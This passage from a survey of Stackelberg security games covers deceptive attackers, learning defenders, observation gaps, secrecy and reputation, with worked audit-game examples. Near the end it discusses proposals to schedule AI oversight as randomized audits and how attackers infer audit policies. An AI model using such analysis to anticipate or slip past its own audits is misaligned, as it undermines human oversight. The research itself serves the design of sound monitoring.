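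The attacker lied most when the defender started out unsure of the attacker's type, because a single misleading attack has little effect on a defender who is nearly certain. It also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough guards to protect almost everything, since a mistaken belief then did little harm to the coverage. Defenders who allowed for deception avoided most of the heavy losses that deceptive attackers caused to defenders who treated every attack as honest.

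Nguyen and colleagues also considered a defender who commits to a mix in each round but makes no promise about later rounds. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, they proved that an equilibrium exists in which the attacker never lies, provided the defender does not choose between mixes at random. This is consistent with the two-target example of Gan and colleagues, where the defender follows a rule that the attacker can exploit. In equilibrium, the defender's choices already take the attacker's incentives into account.

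### Reacting slowly to impatient attackers

An attacker lies to improve its later payoffs, so the defender can make lying less attractive by waiting before using what it observes. Haghtalab and colleagues analyse an attacker who values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1. A γ of 0.9 could describe an impatient attacker, or one with a 10% chance of leaving the game after each round.

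Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the defender ignores each observation for *D* rounds. A lie can then bring the attacker at most 1 in each round from the *D*th onwards, which is worth

γ^*D* + γ^(*D*+1) + … = γ^*D* / (1 − γ)

to it now. It will never give up more than this amount in the present round. To limit the sacrifice to 0.01, the defender needs these delays:

| Value of next round's payoff (γ) | Delay in rounds |
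|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |

A shorter delay may be enough if lying greatly reduces the attacker's immediate payoff. In the two-target example, an attacker with γ = 0.9 does not benefit from a lie that loses 0.6 now and gains 0.75 per round later if the defender waits 24 rounds.

Even with a delay, an attacker may give a false response when two targets are almost equally attractive, because lying then reduces its payoff very little. The defender's learning method must therefore tolerate errors near the boundaries between regions. Haghtalab and colleagues devised such a method for security games, and the defender can combine it with the delay by keeping each coverage for a batch of rounds. The defender's regret is then logarithmic in the number of rounds, plus a term that rises with 1/(1 − γ). Running *D* copies of a learning method in rotation is simpler but can multiply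 the regret by *D*.

The approach extends to defenders who don't know γ, the attacker's discount factor, but performs less well for them. It requires an attacker less patient than the defender. As γ approaches 1, the delay needed grows without limit, so the approach is of little use against a smuggling organisation that expects to operate for decades.

### Learning from a patient attacker

A result in the economics of pricing seems to rule out learning from an equally patient opponent. Suppose a seller meets the same buyer in every round, and the buyer values the product at 8, 35 or 96 with equal chances. In a single round, the best price is 96, which earns 32 on average. Over many rounds, no pricing policy can beat charging 96 every time, even one that adjusts the price to the buyer's past decisions, because a patient buyer will refuse a price it would otherwise accept if refusing leads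 to lower prices later.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call this the No Learning Theorem and show that pricing is an unusual case. They study a defender who commits to a policy for the whole game and an attacker who knows the policy, plans ahead and does not discount the future more than the defender does. In one of their examples, the attacker is equally likely to be type X or type Y. Each cell lists the payoffs of the defender, type X and type Y in that order:

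| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 4, 4 | 7, 2, 3 |

The defender's best fixed mix is to play Top with probability 1/3. Type X then plays Left and type Y, who is indifferent, plays Right, which gives the defender 5⅙ on average. In a two-round game, the defender can do better by playing Bottom in the first round. In the second round, the defender plays Bottom again if the attacker played Left, or chooses Top or Bottom with equal probability if the attacker played Right.

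Type Y gets 3 by playing Right in the first round and an average of 5 in the second, for a total of 8. It would also get 8 by playing Left twice, so it is willing to play Right. Type X gets 8 by playing Left twice, but would get only 6.5 by imitating type Y. The attacker's first move therefore reveals its type, and the defender averages 5⅜ per round.

Part of this gain comes from the promised reward rather than information. A defender who knew the attacker's type from the start, but had to use the same mix in both rounds, would average only 5⅙. To separate the two effects, Albert and colleagues constructed a policy whose gain comes from learning alone. The defender plays the best fixed mix until the final round, and only then uses what it has learned.

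This policy works if some group of types responds to the best fixed mix in a way that no other type would, and if a different mix would do better against that group. A type outside the group would have to imitate it in every earlier round, losing something each time, to gain from a single round at the end. In a long enough game, the losses outweigh the gain. The pricing game fails the condition because, at the best price, some buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing, and that buyer loses nothing by imitating others.

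Albert and colleagues proved that when attackers' payoffs are drawn at random, the chance that learning helps approaches one as the number of attacker types grows, as long as the defender has no action that is always best. The proof doesn't establish how much learning helps. Its policy improves only the last of *T* rounds, so the average gain per round shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, although the best policy may gain more. Real attackers' payoffs are not random, and the most dangerous attackers may have payoffs close to the opposite of the defender's.

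This result fits with that of Gan and colleagues, because in both, learning helps a defender who has committed in advance to how it will use the information. If the defender has not committed, an opponent has reason to hide what it knows. Economists call this the ratchet effect. For example, a firm may produce less than it could if it expects the regulator to respond to high output with a stricter target. Whether learning helps also depends on the defender's objective. Albert and colleagues maximise the defender's average payoff over a known distribution of types. They point out that earlier work found a fixed policy to be optimal for a defender who prepares for the worst distribution.

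### Experiments with human attackers

People do not best-respond exactly, so a defender may need to learn how they behave even if it knows what they want. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, recruited people online to play poachers in a park of 25 cells protected by nine rangers. Participants saw the chance that a ranger would be in each cell, along with the reward and the penalty, and chose where to set a snare. Each group played five rounds over several weeks, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five.

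In the first round, every group faced the maximin coverage. After each round, the defender fitted a model of behaviour to the attacks so far and computed the best coverage against that model. The established models assume that people choose attractive cells more often, but not always. A cell's attractiveness in these models depends on its coverage, the number of animals, the penalty and the distance from the poacher's starting point. Kar and colleagues compared three of these models with a new one called SHARP and with a defender who never changed the maximin coverage.

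Re-estimating hurt the defender badly at first. In the second round, all three established models did significantly worse than maximin. In one version of the park, the defender's payoff was −5.26 with one of these models, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. In another version, that same model took all five rounds to overtake maximin in total payoff, and the other two never overtook it.

Kar and colleagues attribute the early losses to the kind of data the defender had. The participants had seen only a narrow range of coverage probabilities, so the defender could infer little from their choices about how they would respond to other probabilities, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. The participants also adapted to their own results. About 75% of those who had succeeded in one round attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed.

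SHARP accounts for both problems. It adjusts the attractiveness of cells according to past successes and failures in similar cells, and gives these adjustments little weight in the early rounds. It did better than the other models in every round after the first. Kar and colleagues consider the early rounds particularly important because a real round of patrols can last for months, and a park may not recover the animals it loses. The defender may also have to start learning again when conditions in the park change.

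## What the attacker can observe, and when secrecy is better

The case for commitment assumes that the attacker knows how likely the defender is to take each action. Many attackers must instead estimate these probabilities from the defender's past actions. The observation gap is what the defender loses because the attacker relies on an estimate. It can stay large even after the attacker has watched for a long time, and its size depends on the defender's policy.

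### Estimating the odds in the audit game

Suppose the attacker in the audit game watches for some days and treats the share of days with an inspection as the true inspection probability. It attacks if that share is below half, refrains if it is above half, and tosses a coin if it is exactly half.

If the defender inspects with probability 1/2, the attacker's count of inspections is as likely to fall below half as above it. The attacker therefore attacks half the time, and the defender averages 1.5 instead of 2.5. This remains true however long the attacker watches, because the estimate gets closer to 1/2 but still falls below it just as often.

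At an inspection probability of 0.6, a longer record makes an attack much less likely. After 10 observations there is a 17% chance of four inspections or fewer and a 20% chance of exactly five, so the chance of an attack is 27%. The defender then averages 2.4 − 2 × 0.27, or about 1.87. After 100 observations the chance of an attack is 2%.

| Inspection probability | Chance of attack after 10 observations | Defender's payoff | Chance of attack after 100 observations | Defender's payoff | Payoff if the attacker knows the policy |
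|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.51 | 48% | 1.54 | 42% | 1.65 | 2.49 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 1.87 | 2% | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 2.16 | 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After *n* observations, the attacker's estimate of the inspection probability is typically off by about 0.5/√*n*, which is 0.16 for 10 observations and 0.05 for 100. A margin of 0.1 above the threshold is smaller than the typical error after 10 observations and twice the typical error after 100. The best inspection probability is about 0.79 against an attacker with 10 observations and 0.62 against one with 100, so the best margin is close to 1/√*n* in both cases. A defender who inspects with probability 0.51 needs the attacker to make about 10,000 observations to get the reliability that 0.6 achieves with 100.

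### How quickly the gap closes

In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study this problem for a defender who uses the same mix in every round and an opponent who responds to the frequencies observed so far. They call the loss the inferability gap. They measure the randomness of a mix by ν, the square root of the sum of *x*(1 − *x*) over the probabilities *x* of the defender's actions. In the audit game, ν is 0.71 at an inspection probability of 1/2, 0.42 at 0.9 and zero at 1.

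Let *d* be the distance from the defender's mix to the nearest mix at which the attacker would change its response. With the defender's payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the gap in round *k* is at most

ν / (*d* × √(*k* − 1)).

The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*k*, and it is smaller for policies that are less random or further from the boundary. A defender who always takes the same action has no gap after the first round, because a single observation reveals the whole policy.

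This bound is often far above the true loss. With an inspection probability of 0.6 and 100 observations, the bound is about 1.5 in the units of the audit game, while the true loss is 0.04. Karabag and colleagues also derive a second bound that falls exponentially with the number of rounds. It implies that the total loss from a mix at a fixed distance from the boundary stays limited, however long the game lasts.

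A defender who wants nearly the full Stackelberg value cannot keep its mix that far from the boundary. Karabag and colleagues construct a two-by-two game in which every mix within ε of the best value is so close to the boundary that the gap remains at least ε for roughly 1/(32ε²) rounds. For ε = 0.01, this is about 250 rounds once the smaller terms in their formula are included.

Their main example is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car's software fixes the probability that it stops, and both sides choose at once:

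| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

A pedestrian who knows the odds waits if the car stops more than half the time, so the car gets about 1 on average by stopping just over half the time. But a pedestrian who has seen only one encounter waits if the car stopped, which gives the car an average of 1 in the second encounter, and crosses if it drove on, which gives the car an average of −4. The car's average in the second encounter is therefore −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always stopping.

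Karabag and colleagues tested the idea on 24 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator. Each participant drove up to a junction 15 times against each of two automated cars, each with a stopping probability of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. The payoffs matched the table, with the human driver in the pedestrian's place. If the drivers had known these probabilities, the car that stopped 60% of the time would have earned 0.8 per encounter, against 0.5 for the 75% car and 0.2 for the 90% car. In the experiment, the 60% car did worse than both, and its average payoff was negative.

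Most participants guessed 50% before they had seen anything, and they moved away from that guess more slowly than the record justified. They also tended to stop when the record suggested driving on, so the cars that rarely stopped earned more than the theory predicted. The exact averages are uncertain because there were about eight sets of encounters for each stopping probability, but the 60% car did poorly, as the theory predicts.

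How long a defender should favour predictability depends on the game. In simulations of 10,000 random games with four actions on each side, the mixed strategies that were best against a fully informed opponent took about 45 rounds to overtake simpler policies in average payoff, and many real attackers will never see that many comparable patrols.

### Why errors help in some games and hurt in others

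In a zero-sum game, an attacker who misreads the policy can only hurt itself, and the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) gives an example in which the defender has two actions and takes the first with probability *p*. The attacker has three responses, which give the defender payoffs of *p*, 1 − *p* and 3 − 4*p*. The defender's best commitment is *p* = 1/2, where the first two responses give it 1/2 and the third gives it 1.

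Now suppose the attacker sees only one past action. If it sees the first action, it concludes that *p* is 1 and picks the third response, which appears to give the defender the lowest payoff, 3 − 4 = −1. But *p* is actually 1/2, so the defender gets 1. If the attacker sees the second action, it picks the first response and the defender gets 1/2. The defender averages 3/4, which is 50% more than its Stackelberg value. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the attacker sees more actions.

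Outside zero-sum games, the attacker's error can hurt the defender, as it does in the audit game. Muthukumar and Sahai prove this for games in which the defender has two actions. If the best commitment mixes both actions and the defender's payoff jumps at that mix, the defender's average payoff stays below the Stackelberg value even as the number of observations grows without limit. The attacker's harmful response lies just across the boundary from the planned one, so small errors keep producing it. Only large errors produce responses that are better for the defender than the planned one, and large errors soon become rare.

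Karabag and colleagues find the same pattern with a different approach. When a game is almost purely competitive or almost purely cooperative, some policy earns nearly the Stackelberg value even against an opponent who has to estimate that policy. In a nearly cooperative game, the defender can settle on a single predictable action that suits both sides. The observation gap matters most between these extremes, where the two sides' interests partly align and the defender still wants to randomise.

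The audit game is typical in this respect, since Bulinski and colleagues proved that nearly every best commitment that is a true mix is unstable. They also estimate how far the defender's payoff drops if the attacker picks, among its own best responses, the one that is worst for the defender. In the audit game the drop is 2. If the defender's payoffs are drawn at random between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the best commitment is a mix with a drop of Δ or less is at most proportional to Δ/*W*. Tiny drops are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely, although this does not show that most drops are large.

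Muthukumar and Sahai fix this by moving the mix away from the boundary, into the region where the attacker strictly prefers the desired response. The margin has to shrink more slowly than the attacker's error in estimating the mix, so that the attacker becomes less likely to choose a different response as observations accumulate. The defender's payoff then falls short of the Stackelberg value by roughly order (*m*/*N*)^*q* for any *q* below 1/2, where *N* is the number of observations and *m* is the dimension of the defender's choice. Computing the new mix takes almost no extra work once the defender has solved the linear programs for the exact Stackelberg solution.

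The method needs more observations than the defender has dimensions, or the attacker's estimate is too poor to work with. It also performs worse when the region of desired responses is narrow, because a mix that moves away from one boundary soon approaches another. For small games, Muthukumar and Sahai searched directly for the best possible mix and found that their adjusted mixes came close to it even with few observations.

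They also show that a defender can gain little by deliberately confusing the attacker. Against an attacker with *N* observations, no mix earns the defender more than the Stackelberg value plus an amount proportional to 1/√*N*. A defender who expects attackers to watch for long therefore does best to make its policy easy to read.

### Attackers who respond noisily

Even an attacker who knows the odds exactly may choose badly, through haste or because its own aims are unclear. In quantal response, a common model of such mistakes, the attacker picks each option with probability proportional to exp(λ × its average payoff from that option), so better options are more likely but every option has some chance. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response.

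In the audit game, an inspection probability of 1/2 makes both options equally good for the attacker, so it attacks half the time at every λ and the defender gets 1.5. Other mixes do better:

| λ | Payoff from inspecting with probability 0.51 | Payoff from 0.6 | Best probability and its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 0.94, giving 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 2.16 | 0.68, giving 2.27 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 0.53, giving 2.47 |

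Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the first result in *Beyond Best Response*. When the attacker has several best responses to the exact Stackelberg mix, the usual calculation uses the payoff from the one that is best for the defender. If the attacker's choices are even slightly noisy, the defender instead gets close to the plain average of the payoffs from all of them. In the audit game that is the average of 2.5 and 0.5, so the usual calculation overstates the defender's payoff by 1.

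They applied this to a computer network in which the defender places decoys and the attacker picks a machine. Real networks contain many interchangeable machines, such as three copies of a server with the same flaw, which are equally attractive to an attacker. Under one version of the standard scoring system for software flaws, the exact Stackelberg mix left five targets tied for the attacker, and the calculation overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point. Under another version, nine targets tied, with defender payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7, and the calculation overstated the payoff by about 17 points.

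Rahman and colleagues then compared the exact Stackelberg mix with one designed for a noisy attacker. The second mix earned more in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, and in all 25 settings of the game's parameters, by between 46% and 175%. For moderately rational attackers the two mixes were almost the same, and the difference came from how they treated the tied targets. The attackers were simulated, and the exact mix relies on ties being broken in the defender's favour. A defender who had left a rough margin would have got part of the gain, just as inspecting 60% of the time in the audit game earns 2.16 of the possible 2.27 when λ is 10.

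A noisier attacker is not always easier to defend against. In the audit game, the defender can get 2 against a purely random attacker by never inspecting, but only about 1.5 against one with λ near 1.1, which responds too weakly for inspections to deter it reliably. Rahman and colleagues found a similar low point in the defender's payoff in their network at λ = 0.5, which makes a moderately noisy attacker the most damaging kind.

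Robust methods allow for any nearly optimal reply without modelling the attacker's noise, and they can do better than quantal response when the defender has the wrong value of λ. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) studies an attacker who dislikes risk. Such an attacker may do best by randomizing over its actions, in which case solving one linear program for each attacker action no longer finds the defender's best commitment.

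### Hiding part of the defence

A defender could also conceal how many guards it has, for example by putting some officers in plain clothes. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) is about when such concealment is better than full publication.

In the paper's example, a police station protects districts A, B and C. On any day it is equally likely to have one patrol unit or two. If the attacker strikes an unguarded district, he gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If the district is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

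If the police publish everything and have one unit, they guard A and B with probability 1/2 each and lose 6 on average. With two units, they guard A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. Each district is then worth 1.5 to the attacker on average, so the police lose 1.5.

Suppose instead that the police always put the second unit in plain clothes. The attacker then sees one unit every day and cannot tell whether there is a second. On days with two units, the police guard both A and B. Over all days, each of these districts is guarded three quarters of the time, so the attacker expects 3 from either and still prefers them to C. The police lose 6 on days with one unit and nothing on days with two.

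The result changes if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C. Under full publication, the attacker is indifferent on days with two units, and the police now prefer that it attack C, which gives them an expected payoff of 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. They can make it choose C with a tiny shift in coverage.

| | Publish everything | Hide the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum payoffs** | −3.75 | −3 |
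| **Gain of 8 from an arrest in C** | −2.75 | −3 |

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the defender does at least as well by hiding its resources as by publishing them, however many guards it has. Publishing cannot steer the attacker towards a choice that benefits the defender in such a game, while an attacker who doesn't know the number of guards may choose poorly. Steering becomes more valuable when the two sides' payoffs are less closely opposed.

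Researchers generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight guards to find when hiding a defence policy is better than publishing it. They varied a weight that runs from 0, where the two sides' payoffs are unrelated, to 1, where the game is zero-sum. Hiding was better above a weight of about 0.93, and publishing was better below it. They argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would explain why police forces use both marked cars and plain clothes. That threshold depends on how they drew the payoffs, and it is hard to judge whether a real conflict falls above or below it.

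The table compares secrecy without commitment to commitment without secrecy, but a defender may be able to have both. The police could announce that they will always show one unit and that a second unit, when they have one, will be in plain clothes. The attacker would know this rule but couldn't tell which days had a second unit, so with the zero-sum payoffs the police would again average −3. A defender that can commit to such a rule does at least as well as with either option in the table, because it could also commit to either of those.

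### What it costs to reveal the actual deployment

An attacker who learns where the guards are today is much more dangerous than one who knows only how likely each placement is. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder that is already inside a network and moves from machine to machine towards a valuable target. The defender protects a fixed number of machines and returns at random times to clear out intruders. The intruder makes an average of two moves between visits. Its chance of completing *n* moves before the next visit is (2/3)^*n*, or 44% for two moves and 13% for five.

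Kouam and Rass compare three intruders. The informed intruder sees which machines the defender has protected, the blind one considers every machine equally likely to be protected, and the third holds beliefs that the defender can influence through the information it reveals. Their defender does not randomise, because Kouam and Rass consider random choices hard to carry out in a working organisation.

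One of their small examples shows how this restriction hurts the defender. An intruder can take either of two short routes to the target, which each succeed 80% of the time, or a long one, which succeeds 35% of the time. The defender can block one machine. An intruder who knows which one is blocked takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender tossed a coin to decide which short route to block and concealed only the result, the intruder would succeed 40% of the time, even if it knew about the coin. The defender is therefore harmed by revealing which route it blocked, rather than by revealing the odds.

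In larger networks, the value of secrecy depended on how many routes the intruder had. Kouam and Rass used attack maps of two industrial robots and a test website called Unguard. In one of the robots, the MiR100, almost every route passes through the same few machines. The best defence was the same against all three intruders, so hiding it would have gained nothing. In Unguard, which has many parallel routes, the best defence depended on what the intruder knew.

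| Network | Intruder's success with five machines protected in the best way | With the shortest routes protected |
|---|---|---|
| MiR100 robot (16 points, few routes) | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| Unguard website (33 points, many routes) | 9% | 27.5% |

Kouam and Rass also prove that a defender who plans for a known distribution of beliefs among intruders never does worse, on average, than one who plans for a fully informed intruder. To gain from this, the defender has to know what intruders believe. In Unguard, a defence designed for the wrong kind of intruder performed noticeably worse.

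### Evidence from systems in use

Several agencies have scheduled patrols with Stackelberg models. Bulinski and colleagues list ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport, IRIS for US air marshals, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard and PAWS for patrols against poachers. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that such systems have saved the US government more than $100 million.

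These deployments show that large organisations can draw up random schedules and follow them, but they provide much less evidence about attackers. Saving money shows that the schedules use staff efficiently, but an agency could do that even if no attacker had ever studied a patrol. Serious attacks on airports, flights and ports are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of deterrence. Poaching is common enough to provide usable data, but rangers find mainly the snares in places they search, so the data depend on where rangers patrol as well as on what poachers do.

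Researchers therefore rely on judgement about how much attackers see. Guo and colleagues consider the usual assumption of extensive surveillance unrealistic, and Muthukumar and Sahai expect attackers to see a limited number of deployments. PROTECT allowed for imperfect responses and, as Rahman and colleagues report, was the first deployed system to use quantal response. Most direct evidence on behaviour comes from experiments such as the online poaching game of Kar and colleagues.

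This uncertainty matters little for airport checkpoints, because their best published coverage also works against a single-target attacker who has not seen it. It matters more for air marshals, who have no such guarantee. A defender in a position like the one in the audit game needs to know more about how many attackers know its policy. If it inspects 60% of the time, it gets 2.4 from attackers who know the policy and 0.4 from those who attack without having looked, so it does better than by never inspecting only if more than 30% of attackers know the policy.

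Kim and colleagues propose planning AI oversight in the same way, with auditors randomly spreading limited checks over training data, pre-release tests and systems in use. They consider it cautious to assume that the attacker knows the audit policy. This is correct in zero-sum games, but the assumption can mislead a defender whose inspections, like those in the audit game, are useful only as a deterrent.

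## What makes a published policy believable

In the audit game, the defender always gains 1 by skipping an inspection, so a published promise to inspect half the time is not believable on its own. The defender needs some other reason to keep it, such as a reputation that will be valuable in later rounds, or an outside constraint, such as a law, that takes the choice away.

### The chain-store paradox

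The theory of reputation grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten described in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store faces local rivals one after another, and each decides whether to enter its market. If a rival enters, the store can fight a price war or share the market. In the version in Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), a price war costs each side 1, sharing gives the store nothing and the rival a profit, and the store earns more than 1 whenever a rival stays out.

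The store would like to scare off later rivals by fighting early ones. But it has nobody left to scare when it meets the last rival, so the backward reasoning from the 100-round audit game applies again, and every rival enters and the store never fights. Selten found this hard to reconcile with how people would plausibly behave, and looked for an explanation in the limits of human reasoning. Wolitzky illustrates the difficulty with 1,000 rivals, of whom the first 100 have all entered and met a price war. According to the theory, the next rival should still enter.

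In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found an answer that keeps the players rational but adds a little doubt about the store. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the store is tough and always fights. An ordinary store can then gain by fighting, because rivals may take it for a tough one. If a rival earns 1 from a shared market, it enters only when it expects a price war with a probability below 1/2. Working back from the end, when *k* rivals are left to play, the next one stays out if the probability that the store is tough is above (1/2)^*k*. Since 0.01 lies between 1/128 and 1/64, the first 994 of 1,000 rivals stay out, and entry begins only when six are left.

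Whether a published policy is believable seems to depend on which type of store the rivals have in mind. A 1% chance that the store is the type that always shares would change nothing. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that a theorist can support a wide range of outcomes in a long game by choosing which unusual type to assume.

### How many attacks a reputation costs

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) avoided this problem by finding a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff instead of working out how the players behave in equilibrium. The bound holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the player's opponents consider possible.

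In the audit game, suppose a new attacker arrives each round, sees everything that happened before, and attacks only if it expects an inspection with a probability below 1/2. Attackers start with a 1% belief that the defender is of a type that always inspects. An ordinary defender can imitate that type by inspecting every time. After each inspection, attackers update their belief by Bayes' rule:

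new belief = old belief ÷ probability they had given to an inspection.

An attack happens only when the denominator, the probability that attackers assign to an inspection, is below 1/2, so every attack that meets an inspection more than doubles the belief. Six such attacks raise it from 1% to above 64%. Attackers then expect an inspection with a probability of at least 64%, so they stop attacking. The limit is log(0.01)/log(0.5), or about 6.6, so at most six attacks can meet an inspection before they stop. Even an initial belief of one in a million would raise the limit only to 19.

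Each attack lowers the defender's payoff by 2, so six attacks lower it by 12. A defender that inspects every time therefore earns at least 188 over 100 rounds, compared with 100 for a defender without a reputation. An equilibrium strategy must earn the defender at least as much as this imitation, or the defender would switch to imitating.

The attacks may all come at the start, so the defender's guarantee depends on its patience. If it values a payoff in the next round at 99% of the same payoff now, its average payoff is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or 1.88. At 90%, the guarantee is only 1.06, hardly more than the 1 it could get by never inspecting.

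Wolitzky points out that attackers only have to expect an inspection. They may expect one without being convinced that the defender is the unusual type, because an ordinary defender has a reputation to protect.

Attackers must also be able to see the behaviour the defender wants to be known for. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a firm whose effort customers can judge only after buying. If nobody buys, the firm has no chance to show its effort. A tax office that promises leniency to people who confess has the same problem if nobody confesses.

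### Reputations for a lottery

A reputation for inspecting every time is worth at most 2 a round in the audit game. To get close to the Stackelberg value of 2.5, the defender needs a reputation for inspecting at random only slightly more than half the time, which is much harder to build. A day without an inspection is consistent with the published lottery, but also with a defender who has stopped inspecting. A day with an inspection is also weaker evidence that the defender is following the published policy than it would be if that policy were to inspect every time.

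Mailath and Samuelson measure how much attackers learn from a round by the relative entropy between the true odds and the odds they expected. If the defender inspects with probability *p* and attackers expected *q*, this is

*p* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The relative entropy between the defender's policy and the attackers' forecast, summed over all rounds, has an expected value of at most −ln(initial belief), which is 4.6 for a belief of 1%. An attack occurs only when attackers expect inspection with a probability *q* below 1/2. If the defender always inspects, each attack adds at least 0.69 to the total, which again gives a limit of six attacks. If it inspects two thirds of the time, an attack can add as little as 0.057, and the expected number of attacks can reach 81.

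The next table applies this bound to the audit game. Each row assumes attackers believe there is a 1% chance that the defender always follows that row's lottery.

| Inspection probability | Most attacks to expect | Guaranteed average over 100 rounds | Over 1,000 rounds | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1.72 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 2/3 | 81 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.32 |
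| 0.6 | 229 | 0.40 | 1.94 | 2.35 |

A defender who expects only 100 rounds should aim for a reputation it can build quickly, such as one for inspecting every time, even though inspecting that often is wasteful. For a policy of inspecting with probability 0.51, the limit is about 23,000 attacks, so almost no real defender could build that reputation.

In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to lotteries and to actions that opponents see only through noisy signals. For almost all payoffs, as the long-lived player becomes more patient, the lowest and highest payoffs it can get in equilibrium both approach the full Stackelberg value. This requires different strategies to produce different patterns of signals, and opponents to give some probability to types whose lotteries are close to the best one. The theorem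 therefore justifies the Stackelberg value as a prediction for very patient defenders, but it does not show that a defender can get that value within a realistic number of rounds.

Outside information about the defender can also weaken a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson consider a signal in every round that points to the defender's true type with a fixed accuracy, whatever the defender does. Their bound applies to a very patient defender in the audit game who tries to build a reputation for inspecting every time. If the signal is a stream of leaks from the inspectorate that are right 60% of the time, the defender can still guarantee itself about 1.77 a round. At 70% the guarantee falls to about 1.02, and above roughly 78% it disappears.

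### Why reputations fade

The bounds describe the average payoff from the start of the game, and the early rounds dominate that average unless the defender is extremely patient. Much later play can be quite different. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that an ordinary player cannot keep a reputation forever if opponents see its actions only through noise, the behaviour it is reputed for would not be an equilibrium of the single round, and opponents have only one best response to that behaviour.

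After a long good record, one more report of a missing inspection hardly changes what attackers believe, because they attribute it to noise. The defender can then skip an inspection with almost no harm to its reputation, and gains 1 that day. Attackers understand this temptation. If they expected the ordinary defender to behave exactly like the committed one, the ordinary defender would start skipping inspections and their expectation would be wrong. The two types must therefore behave differently, if only slightly, and over a long enough time attackers learn from the difference that an ordinary defender is not committed.

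In the main example of Cripps and colleagues, a long-lived player has the same payoffs as the defender in the audit game, and its opponents change their response at the same threshold of one half. Mailath and Samuelson work out a case in which each signal about the player's action is right two times in three. In terms of inspections, if attackers are certain of the defender's type, the only equilibrium outcome is that it never inspects and every attacker attacks, which gives the defender 1 a round. A patient defender averages more than 1.75 if attackers think there is a small chance that it is a type that always inspects. Yet in some equilibria with that average, play almost certainly ends in no inspections and constant attacks.

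The result also covers published lotteries when attackers see every inspection perfectly, because one day's action is only a noisy sign of the odds of inspection. One exception is a lottery that leaves attackers indifferent between attacking and refraining. In the audit game, a patient defender can inspect half the time for ever if attackers always refrain after a day with an inspection and attack about half the time after a day without one. The defender then has no reason to skip an inspection, since the extra attacks the next day would cancel the gain from skipping. But the defender averages only 2 a round, because attackers still attack a quarter of the time.

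Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if doubt about the player's type is renewed, which changes of leadership can do. Wolitzky reports a 2012 result in which the long-lived player has a small chance of being replaced in each round, and the new player's type is drawn afresh. From any point in the game, the player then has the same guarantee as one who starts with a reputation equal to the original belief times the chance of replacement. If both are 1%, the starting belief is one in 10,000 and the limit is 13 attacks. A police force that changes its chief from time to time might therefore keep its reputation longer than one that never does, although each new chief would have to accept losses to rebuild it.

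### Patient attackers

All of this assumes that attackers care only about the current round. A smuggling ring that plans years ahead may see the defender inspect every day, expect the inspections to continue, and still not respond as the defender wishes. The ring has only learned what the defender does while the ring behaves as it always has, so it doesn't know what would happen if it changed its behaviour.

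In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a long-lived player would get 10 a round if its opponent always chose the best response, which also gives the opponent 10. Another response gives the opponent 9 and hurts the long-lived player. The opponent thinks there is a 10% chance that it faces an enforcer, who will punish it for ever if it stops alternating between the two responses. The opponent averages 9.5 by alternating and would average at most 9.1 if it stopped, so it never tests whether the threat is real. The long-lived player can therefore end up with little more than 1 a round, however patient it is and however often it takes the action it wants to be known for.

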